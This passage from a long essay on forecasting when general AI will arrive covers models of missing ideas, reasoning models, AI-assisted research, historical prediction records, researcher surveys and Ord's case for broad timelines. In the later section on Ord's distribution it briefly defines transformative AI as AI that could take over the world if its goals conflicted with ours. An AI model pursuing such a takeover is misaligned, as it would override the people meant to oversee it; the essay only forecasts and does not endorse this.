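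A forecaster can apply the same model to the guesses above, assuming one new idea every four years. Giving equal weight to Yudkowsky's zero, one and two ideas produces a median wait of 2.1 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 11. If we take Hassabis's 50% chance in April that no new ideas are needed, and split the other half evenly between one idea and two, there is a 68% chance that every needed idea will be found within three years. He could therefore have shortened his date to two or three years without changing his mind about how many ideas are needed, as long as he expected the remaining engineering to go quickly.

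The pace of discovery is the weakest input because it depends on which discoveries are counted. The image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 are five and seven years apart, but including lesser ideas shortens the gaps. An important discovery also may not supply something general AI still needs. If only half of important discoveries do, the waits double in the four rows of the table that assume a steady pace and grow by less in the two where the pace accelerates.

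We also don't know how many ideas are missing, and finding one may reveal another. If at least one is missing now, and each discovery has an even chance of revealing another, the chance of finding the last one stays at about 12% a year until it is found. The median wait is then 5.5 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 18.4 years. Ord warns that there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten, which is a reason to prefer this model to one that assumes a fixed number of missing ideas.

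### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

To train a reasoning model, developers give it problems with checkable answers and have it write out a long chain of steps. They then adjust the model so that chains ending in a correct answer become more likely, and repeat this many times. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, when many commentators thought that progress had stalled. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 had done only a little better than guessing, while o1 roughly matched people with doctorates in the subject.

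Reasoning models had a large enough effect to count as a breakthrough, but they combined old ideas. Reinforcement learning dates back decades, and researchers had shown by 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. Hassabis told Y Combinator that today's reasoning models revive methods from AlphaGo, and that his researchers are retrying other ideas from that period at a larger scale. Amodei's hypothesis also allows for such a change, since his list includes a better training goal. He can count reasoning models as more scaling, while someone who thinks general AI still needs new ideas can count them as a new idea.

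Earlier models were probably too unreliable for the method to work. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 50-step chain without a mistake about once in 200 attempts, which leaves very few successes to reinforce. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 60% of attempts. So scaling seems to have made a known idea work. General AI may likewise depend on an idea that has already been published but won't work until models are more reliable. In that case, a forecaster who extrapolates trends could get the date right even if they were wrong to think that no idea was missing.

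Forecasters did put odds on some of what reasoning models later achieved. In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, recorded their chances that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16% and Christiano less than 8%. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Both men could estimate the odds without having to name the method, though they thought success by 2025 was unlikely.

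Amodei says that progress since 2023 has gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wouldn't have predicted that code would lead the way. This is his own recollection, so it deserves less weight than odds written down in advance. But it fits the same pattern, in which a forecaster gets the overall pace about right and doesn't foresee how the progress comes about.

### Can AI supply the ideas?

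If AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves, the slow pace of past discoveries is no longer a good guide to the pace of future ones. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He also said that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, although Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that it is not yet fully autonomous.

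The clearest evidence of help is in programming. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's average engineer was shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Three months later, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it "led" work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company's overall pace of progress had risen much less; METR estimated in November that it had not quite doubled.

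One would expect such a gap if coding isn't the main bottleneck. Suppose that half of the four years it takes to find an idea is spent deciding what to try, and the other half building and running experiments. If AI makes the second half ten times as fast, the total falls from 4 years to 2.2. Even if experiments took no time, it would fall only to 2. Ord suspects that choosing experiments and spotting the important conceptual problems are the real constraint. The best reply is that someone who can run ten times as many experiments doesn't have to be as good at choosing them, so the extra experiments may replace some of the judgement.

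Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this more directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since July, but the agents failed at the part of research that the dispute is about. OpenAI's own "research intern" likewise works only under direction.

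The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In 2026 an AI system disproved the conjecture. Ord considers the result impressive because it linked two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others could contain errors. If the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis also holds up, it will be hard to argue that AI only recombines what people already know.

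But in most of these cases a person had already posed the question. Ord points out that there are infinitely many true mathematical statements and that mathematicians have to pick the interesting ones. He ranks inventing a new branch of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, higher still. Hassabis similarly told Kantrowitz that coming up with a great conjecture is much harder than solving one. Ord accepts that AI may learn to do this too. Mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, and they moved on to other work after calculators took that over.

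This objection applies less to AI research than to mathematics, because researchers looking for a way to make models learn continually already know the question. The greater difficulty is checking the answer. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power. Testing a new way of training a model may take weeks and thousands of chips, and a method that works in a small model often fails in a large one. Ord gives the extreme example of an AI that learns to run a café by trial and error, and might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. AI research falls between the proof and the café, so success in mathematics is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success in AI research.

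Even if AI could do every part of research, progress might not keep accelerating. Ord thinks it might flatten as the remaining problems get harder. The rows in the table that show acceleration are based on the assumption that it won't.

### What would settle it

Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can produce fundamental ideas. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) instead gives a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 discoveries as the target. Passing either version would be impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model needs,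 so the system might fail for lack of training data. The examiners would also have to avoid hinting at the problem, because noticing the conflict between Newtonian gravity and special relativity was part of Einstein's achievement.

His other test is whether an AI can invent a game as good as Go from a short description: the rules take five minutes to learn, the game takes a lifetime to master, and a match fits into an afternoon. He thinks today's systems can't. But he told Y Combinator that a creative enough person might get such a game out of them, in which case the only thing missing would be better use of the systems.

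Neither test shows what general AI requires. The transformer was a less radical step than general relativity, since its designers built it largely around attention, which translation researchers already used. An AI could fail Hassabis's test and still find an idea comparable to the transformer. It would be more relevant if an AI proposed a training method without a person suggesting the direction, and rival companies then adopted it for their largest models. One such case could be luck, but several within a year or two would justify using the faster rows of the table.

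Building general AI with known methods would show that no new idea was needed, but it is harder to show that one is needed. Until then, the most useful evidence is how well models do at work that no computer can grade. Amodei says that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to other tasks. If he is right, models should improve at choosing research questions or running a business nearly as fast as they do at code, without a new method. If a model learned enough from doing a job to be clearly better at it after six months than in its first week, that would remove the main item from Hassabis's list.

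A stall would take longer to interpret, because a few slow months could result from a chip shortage or a deliberate pause. Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, a further conceptual breakthrough may be necessary. By then, companies probably won't be able to keep multiplying their spending as they have so far. Amodei's ten-year forecast also ends in early 2036, and he estimates a 10% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses" won't exist by then.

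## How dated predictions have turned out

Nobody can fully grade a predicted date for general AI until someone builds it. So far, forecasts can only have been proven wrong by being too early, as those that expected it by 2000 were. A forecast of 2060 could still prove too early, too late or right.

People can check whether smaller milestones, such as a computer beating the world chess champion, happened by the predicted date. The results give some idea of how well a forecaster judges the pace of progress, but they are weaker evidence of how well the same person judges how much progress is still needed to reach general AI.

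### From Turing to Legg

People had made around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, according to an estimate quoted in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, a computer will fool an average questioner 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation | Achieved by 2024, when questioners took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time |
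| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will do any work a person can do within twenty years | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI will arrive around 2010 | Wrong |
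| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer will pass a strict version of Turing's test by 2029 | Still open |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI will arrive around 2028 | Still open |

Like Moravec, Turing forecast the hardware well but not what people would be able to do with it. He expected computers to have about a billion bits of storage, roughly the memory of a home computer in 2000.

Famous failed predictions are a poor sample for judging whether AI researchers are too optimistic, because people repeat the most embarrassing ones. The usual examples are Simon's, which *Timeline of AI timelines* quotes, and Minsky's, which comes from *Life* magazine. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes six public statements from before 1980, all of which put human-level AI less than 30 years away. But when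 the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 colleagues in the early 1970s, their median answer was 50 years. That figure is rough, because Michie apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, but the field as a whole was clearly more cautious than its best-known members. People who make public predictions still tend to give earlier dates than survey respondents do. AI Impacts very roughly estimates the difference at less than a decade.

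Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 at 86% correct, but volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, judged fewer than half of them true. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept nearly the same date for more than 15 years, whereas most forecasters change theirs.

### Always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, general AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if forecasters gave a range, and the year by which they thought human-level AI was 50% likely if they gave one.

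The joke had some truth in it. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and in 13 of the other 33. They found no support for a rival theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

People cite the study mostly for a different finding, that experts' dates look just like everyone else's. That finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each forecaster arrived at a date, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

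| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though the data are sparse. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AGI researchers know something the others don't.

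Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions resembled the rest, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts objects that predictions with short timelines fail first. Suppose that every year for 30 years, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and it never arrives. By the end, about two-thirds of the failed predictions will be ten-year ones and almost none will be thirty-year ones. Failed predictions should therefore look different from the full set. If they don't, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

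Predictions still cluster at around twenty years away after both corrections. A constant rate would produce this pattern, because if a breakthrough that hasn't yet happened always has a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year, the median stays twenty years away. A good forecaster would presumably learn something as the decades pass, but the cluster shows poor forecasting only if forecasters ignored evidence that should have changed the rate.

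### What RAND's experts expected in 1964

The most ambitious early attempt to date breakthroughs was a RAND study, described in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). RAND recruited 82 people, about half of them its own staff and consultants, for panels on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and then answer again. RAND hoped this would stop forceful or famous panelists from swaying the rest.

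Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. The science panel first suggested 49 inventions and breakthroughs. Its members then divided their probabilities for each one among several time periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance of having happened.

Repeated questioning brought the experts closer together. By the end, the middle half of their answers typically spanned five-eighths as many years as at first. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and some of these opinions were not firmly held. The panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in successive rounds, as Gordon and Helmer reworded the question and passed on the panel's reasons.

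The most accurate dates were for work already under way. The space panel expected a global satellite communication system in 1968, and Intelsat completed one in 1969. The science panel expected controlled fusion power in 1986, but there is still no fusion power station. The automation panel expected a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests in 1990, but no machine came close before the 2020s. Other dates were too late. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were 6.1 billion.

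The experts were also too sure that any delay would be short. They typically put the 90% date only 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. With a constant hazard rate, it would be 3.3 times as far away (ln 10 ÷ ln 2). At the typical ratio, a panel that gave fusion a 50% chance by 1986 would have been about 90% sure of it by 2004. People who have seen only the hopeful part of a research programme may treat it like a building job, which they expect to be finished even if it runs late.

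RAND's own retrospective, Bauman (2020), *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, informally lists some hits, such as artificial organs and automatic translation, and some misses, such as control of gravity. Scoring the forecasts properly would be hard. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites several of the 1964 forecasts as too vague to judge. For instance, the panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" by 1975 but never said how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Open Philanthropy also funded a study of at least 400 old long-range forecasts, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, and found its results hard to learn from for similar reasons.

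Gordon and Helmer admitted that the method could not uncover "unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". The science and automation panels considered telepathy and the breeding of intelligent apes for manual labour, but neither listed the personal computer.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers, asking mostly the same questions each time. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, about 740 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The table gives the years by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance.

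| Survey | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| Published September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 |

The median forecast for HLMI hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT in that interval, although Grace and colleagues had also begun inviting authors from more conferences. Neither forecast can be tested yet, but both groups of researchers were predicting the same event from nearly the same evidence, so at least one group's median was far off.

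The gap between the two columns is even harder to defend. Full automation means that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Machines that could do every task, as HLMI requires, could presumably do every job, but respondents put the two about 55 to 100 years apart. Those asked about full automation had first considered a list of particular occupations, which may have made automating all of them seem harder. The size of the effect is also consistent with Alexander's suggestion in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that many respondents were specialists in computer vision or robotics who had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot.

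The survey results may also depend on who replied. Only 17% of the researchers invited in 2022 took part, and a commenter on *2022 AI expert survey results* wondered whether MIRI's logo on the survey had attracted people already worried about AI. The survey's organisers had no data to settle this.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about 32 milestones, and Alexander graded some of the answers in June 2023. At first sight, the 2016 group had done very well. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late or still missing, and only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. The 2022 group appeared to have done very badly. Nine milestones had come earlier than its median forecast and none later, and the researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

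The comparison is a little unfair to the 2022 group. Nearly all their median dates were more than a year away, so a milestone reached within a year of the survey could hardly have arrived later than predicted. Three of the nine had also been reached before the survey began, although the researchers were still wrong to expect a poker program that already existed in 2019 to arrive in 2027. If each of the other 29 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving within the year, about three would have arrived on average. Six did, but ChatGPT accounted for five of them, so this was closer to one large surprise than six separate ones.

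Several more milestones have resolved since Alexander wrote, including two in mathematics:

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
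| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably 2026 |

The Putnam outcome is a score reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model got 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, when the best student got 90. The outcome for theorems is the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. With these two included, the 2016 group's forecasts look less accurate. The forecasts that came close were mostly for tasks the group had expected within ten years, and those for the tasks it thought hardest were wrong by decades.

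Alexander's explanation is that researchers give similar waiting times no matter when they are asked: about three years for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for middling ones and fifty for hard ones. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept the same waiting times, and not at all if they had kept the same dates. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky that the middling tasks were five to ten years away. The two mathematics dates are exceptions, because researchers rightly moved them 24 and 29 years earlier.

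### Platforms, panels and a scenario

Practised forecasters may make better predictions than AI researchers. Metaculus gives more weight to users who have been right before, and Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts clearly beat Laplace's rule of succession on both the AI questions and the others, but by a smaller margin on AI, possibly because those questions were harder.

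Its long-range dates have been less steady. In 2023, its median date for general AI was 2033. If that is about right, users were off by 16 years only two years earlier. The date for an easier question, about "weakly general" AI, has swung more. It moved about 20 years earlier after GPT-3, drifted most of the way back for no obvious reason, and moved earlier again in April 2022, when Google published results from a larger model that mostly confirmed what earlier papers had predicted.

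The forecast date for the main question has hardly changed since 2023, while the date for weakly general AI has moved from about 2026 to August 2028. If progress were on schedule, the date would be expected to stay the same over those three years, whereas under a constant hazard rate it would have become three years later. The delay on the easier question is hard to interpret because that question requires a single system to pass several particular tests, and one highly ranked user told the others that he doubted whether anyone would run them all more than he doubted whether an AI could pass.

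Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, did worse than AI experts on one of the clearest tests so far. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. Reasoning models reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable power to become cheaper than it did, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

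The same institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In the spring of 2026, its median superforecaster put AGI at 2047, and the experts' conditional median was 2050. Both dates are late compared with other current forecasts, partly because the institute's definition of AGI is demanding. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as its 2022 participants did.

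*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, at least at first, by predicting faster progress than occurred. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the middle of 2025, but the best models that summer solved about 75%.

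Applying that pace to the whole scenario would delay its automated coder from March 2027 to the winter of 2027–28. That adjustment already looks doubtful, because in November 2026 the group again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as in the original scenario. The first-year grade was accurate but predicted the second year poorly.

### Early and late

Errors in this record run both ways, and they are often large.

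| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 39 years |
| Controlled fusion power (RAND's science panel, 1964) | 22 years | More than 62 years |
| AI matches the best Putnam students (AI researchers, 2016) | 35 years | 9 years |
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad (superforecasters, 2022) | 13 years | 3 years |
| Five tasks that ChatGPT could do (AI researchers, 2022) | 4 to 10 years | About 3 months |

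The forecasts in the table erred in both directions, so anyone correcting current forecasts for bias has to decide which ones to learn from. People who saw the forecasts of the 1960s fail had good reason to add decades to any date an AI researcher gave them, but by 2022 that habit would have made their own forecasts worse. More recent errors don't justify simply moving dates earlier, either. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, and forecasters in 2016 were too optimistic about *Angry Birds* and folding laundry but far too pessimistic about mathematics, so no single adjustment would have fixed both errors.

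These are conspicuous misses, so they exaggerate the typical error, but in the chess, Putnam and Olympiad cases the actual wait differed from the predicted one by a factor of about four. Metaculus's date for general AI is about six years after July 2026. With a fourfold error, the actual wait could be anything from 18 months to 25 years.

### Does skill on milestones carry over?

A forecaster who has predicted milestones well deserves more trust about the next milestone, but it is less clear that they deserve more trust about general AI, and there is little direct evidence.

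Skill at predicting one milestone doesn't transfer well to others. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between when researchers expected AI to master each task and when it did was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to master *Angry Birds* first. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between its 2022 participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks to humanity. Participants who did well on the short-run questions disagreed about those risks as much as everyone else did.

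Results for political forecasts are more encouraging. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even in short-range forecasts. An advantage in short-range forecasts on a topic is therefore some reason to expect accuracy to fall more slowly on that topic. But the forecasts covered slow-moving matters with a long history, such as which countries acquire nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy warns that even good studies of political forecasting may not apply to events that have never happened before.

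Armstrong and Sotala explain why experts are poorly placed to predict when general AI will arrive. Experts do best on repetitive tasks where they soon find out if they were wrong, and nobody has found out whether they were right about general AI. Forecasters now get more feedback on the steps towards it than they did in 2012. Those who forecast benchmark scores get it every few months, and can learn how quickly new models tend to improve. They can't learn from this feedback what level general AI requires, or whether it needs an idea that no benchmark has yet required.

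The Olympiad medal is the best counterexample, because it did depend on a method that hardly anyone had in mind in 2022. Yudkowsky's odds were about seven times the superforecasters', so someone who had trusted both equally beforehand should then have trusted his view of AI progress about seven times as much as theirs. But the forecast covered three years and a competition with an official marking scheme, while a forecast of general AI usually covers a longer period and has no agreed test for when it has been achieved.

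Judging forecasters by their recent accuracy can also be misleading. Since 2022, AI has mostly beaten expectations, so anyone who always expects fast progress has a good record. Simon would have scored well in those years with the same outlook that made him wrong in 1965. A single forecaster's record over both fast and slow periods would be more informative, and Kokotajlo has something close to one. In 2021 he published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which many readers later admired for its accuracy. Within a year, AI progress had fallen behind the schedule in his next story, *AI 2027*. So even a forecaster with one of the best records in the field may be less accurate the next time he predicts dates on the same subject.

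## Should forecasters name a year at all?

Even forecasters with good records miss by years, and some people conclude that they shouldn't name a year at all. MIRI declines to name one for superintelligence, and titotal, who criticised the models behind *AI 2027*, declines to make yearly forecasts of AI progress. A forecaster who doesn't name a year can still give a probability distribution, describe a scenario, or say which developments should change people's plans.

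### The case for a date

A prediction with a date can fail, and people can learn from the failure. The AI Futures Project could measure how far progress in 2025 fell behind *AI 2027* only because the scenario gave a time for each development.

Forecasters who work out a date also have to choose numbers that others can criticize and correct, which they wouldn't have to do if they said only that AGI might come soon. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), titotal criticized the curves and parameters in the AI Futures Project's published model. Lifland and Kokotajlo still thought that AI might well outperform the best programmers by 2027, but they offered titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The AI Futures Project records that Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 the following month, partly because of corrections to the model.

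People who refuse to choose a date often act as if they had chosen one. A student who starts a six-year doctorate in AI policy is betting that the work will still be useful in six years. titotal advised people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models* replies that someone who rejects a bad model will usually act on an unstated one, such as the assumption that staying in their current job is best. In AI governance, a robust plan may not exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to build expertise first. A compromise between these plans could turn out badly whether AGI arrives in a few years or in 30.

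This is a good argument for having rough odds, but the student doesn't need a single year. The chance that AGI arrives within six years would be enough.

### The case against a single year

People tend to treat a forecast year as a promise. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord observes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

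Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the AI Futures Project began its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, but had moved to 2028 by the time the group published. The group had stressed its uncertainty several times, and repeated in January 2026 that "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". Articles in the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* still implied that it had been confident about 2027, and the title probably contributed to that impression.

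If the named year passes without the event, people may dismiss the whole warning along with the date. Ord expected some of this to happen to *AI 2027*. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander says a careful person has to warn about an event before it happens, so their early warnings look wrong, and people may have stopped listening by the time the event is close. His example is a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. If the patient then keeps doubling the dose, each safe dose is some evidence about the next one, but it doesn't show that every dose is safe.

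A missed date should still count against a forecaster, but how much depends on the probability they gave. Someone who was 90% sure should lose far more credibility than someone who gave a 30% chance. A headline that mentions only the year leaves out that probability.

A date can also look more precise than the evidence allows. titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's time horizons, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the measurements. The table shows when each curve reaches two thresholds that the *AI 2027* forecasters set for a superhuman coder.

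| Assumption about time horizons | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The accelerating curve from *AI 2027*, including help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually, as over the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
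| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves, and thought that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident and leave them unprepared when reality turned out stranger than they had imagined. Mowshowitz objects, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, that titotal was demanding something close to the standards of a physics model before anyone could use a forecast to make life decisions. People have to make those decisions whether or not such a model exists.

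The table gives a strong reason not to rely on any one curve, but it also shows why dates are useful. Nobody had built a superhuman coder by mid-2026, so the first two curves were wrong. If their supporters had predicted only "rapid progress", we would have no clear reason to reject the curves.

### Ord's broad distribution

Ord thinks people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, meaning a probability distribution that covers a wide range of years. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he said that something similar would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who adopts a narrow range has to think that experts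 who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, but Ord points out that, among equals, the other side is right half the time.

He also argues that many of these experts have broad distributions themselves, including Kokotajlo, who is known for his early dates. Ord examined Kokotajlo's distribution for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term:

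| Term | Chance that the AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Present term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would be unprepared nearly two-thirds of the time. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing all this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

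Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the group as somewhat more confident because its models and evidence had improved. The distribution Ord discussed is therefore out of date, but it still shows how much of a forecast a single year leaves out.

Ord's own distribution for when transformative AI will arrive is even broader. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval is 3 to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

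People can score broad distributions too. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive by January 2029, and Ord gave about 10%. Its arrival by then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by nearly three to one, while its absence would favour Ord's by only 90 to 72, or 1.25 to one. The comparison is rough because the two men define the event differently, and people might argue for years about whether AI had met Ord's definition.

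### How much should disagreement count?

Forecasters should widen their distributions in response to disagreement only if the people who disagree deserve similar weight. Suppose one forecaster is sure AGI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2031, another is sure it will arrive between 2040 and 2060, and each considers every date in their range equally likely.

| Weight on the earlier forecaster | Weight on the later forecaster | Combined 80% interval |
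|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Late 2027 to 2056 |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | Mid-2027 to 2044 |
| 95% | 5% | Mid-2027 to late 2030 |

The second row weights the earlier forecaster seven to one, about as strongly as the Mathematical Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Even with those weights, the interval extends into the 2040s. Someone could exclude the later dates only if they were almost certain that the earlier forecaster was right, and no one's record on smaller milestones justifies that much confidence about general AI. Ord's case for a broad distribution therefore holds up well.

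His examples exaggerate the disagreement, though. Amodei and Erdil were predicting different events, so part of the gap between their dates comes from their definitions. But Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The uncertainty could therefore be greater than the spread of their forecasts.

A distribution this wide can still guide some decisions. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and many people can plan with that. The distribution is most useful to people who have a deadline of their own and want to know the chance that AI will arrive before it. An interval of 3 to 100 years doesn't help someone who needs to know whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2032.

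### "Nobody knows" doesn't mean "not soon"

Forecasters who give no date risk a different misunderstanding, because people may hear "nobody knows when" as "not for a long time". In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that human extinction from AI was just one distant possibility among many.

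Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. No one would have any idea what was going to happen, but that would not be a reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1% chance would not show that the ship was safe either, because the length of the list depends on how finely one divides the possibilities.

Ord has a similar example about timing. If experts give the volcano beside a town a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't ignore the risk just because they also think it plausible that the volcano won't erupt.

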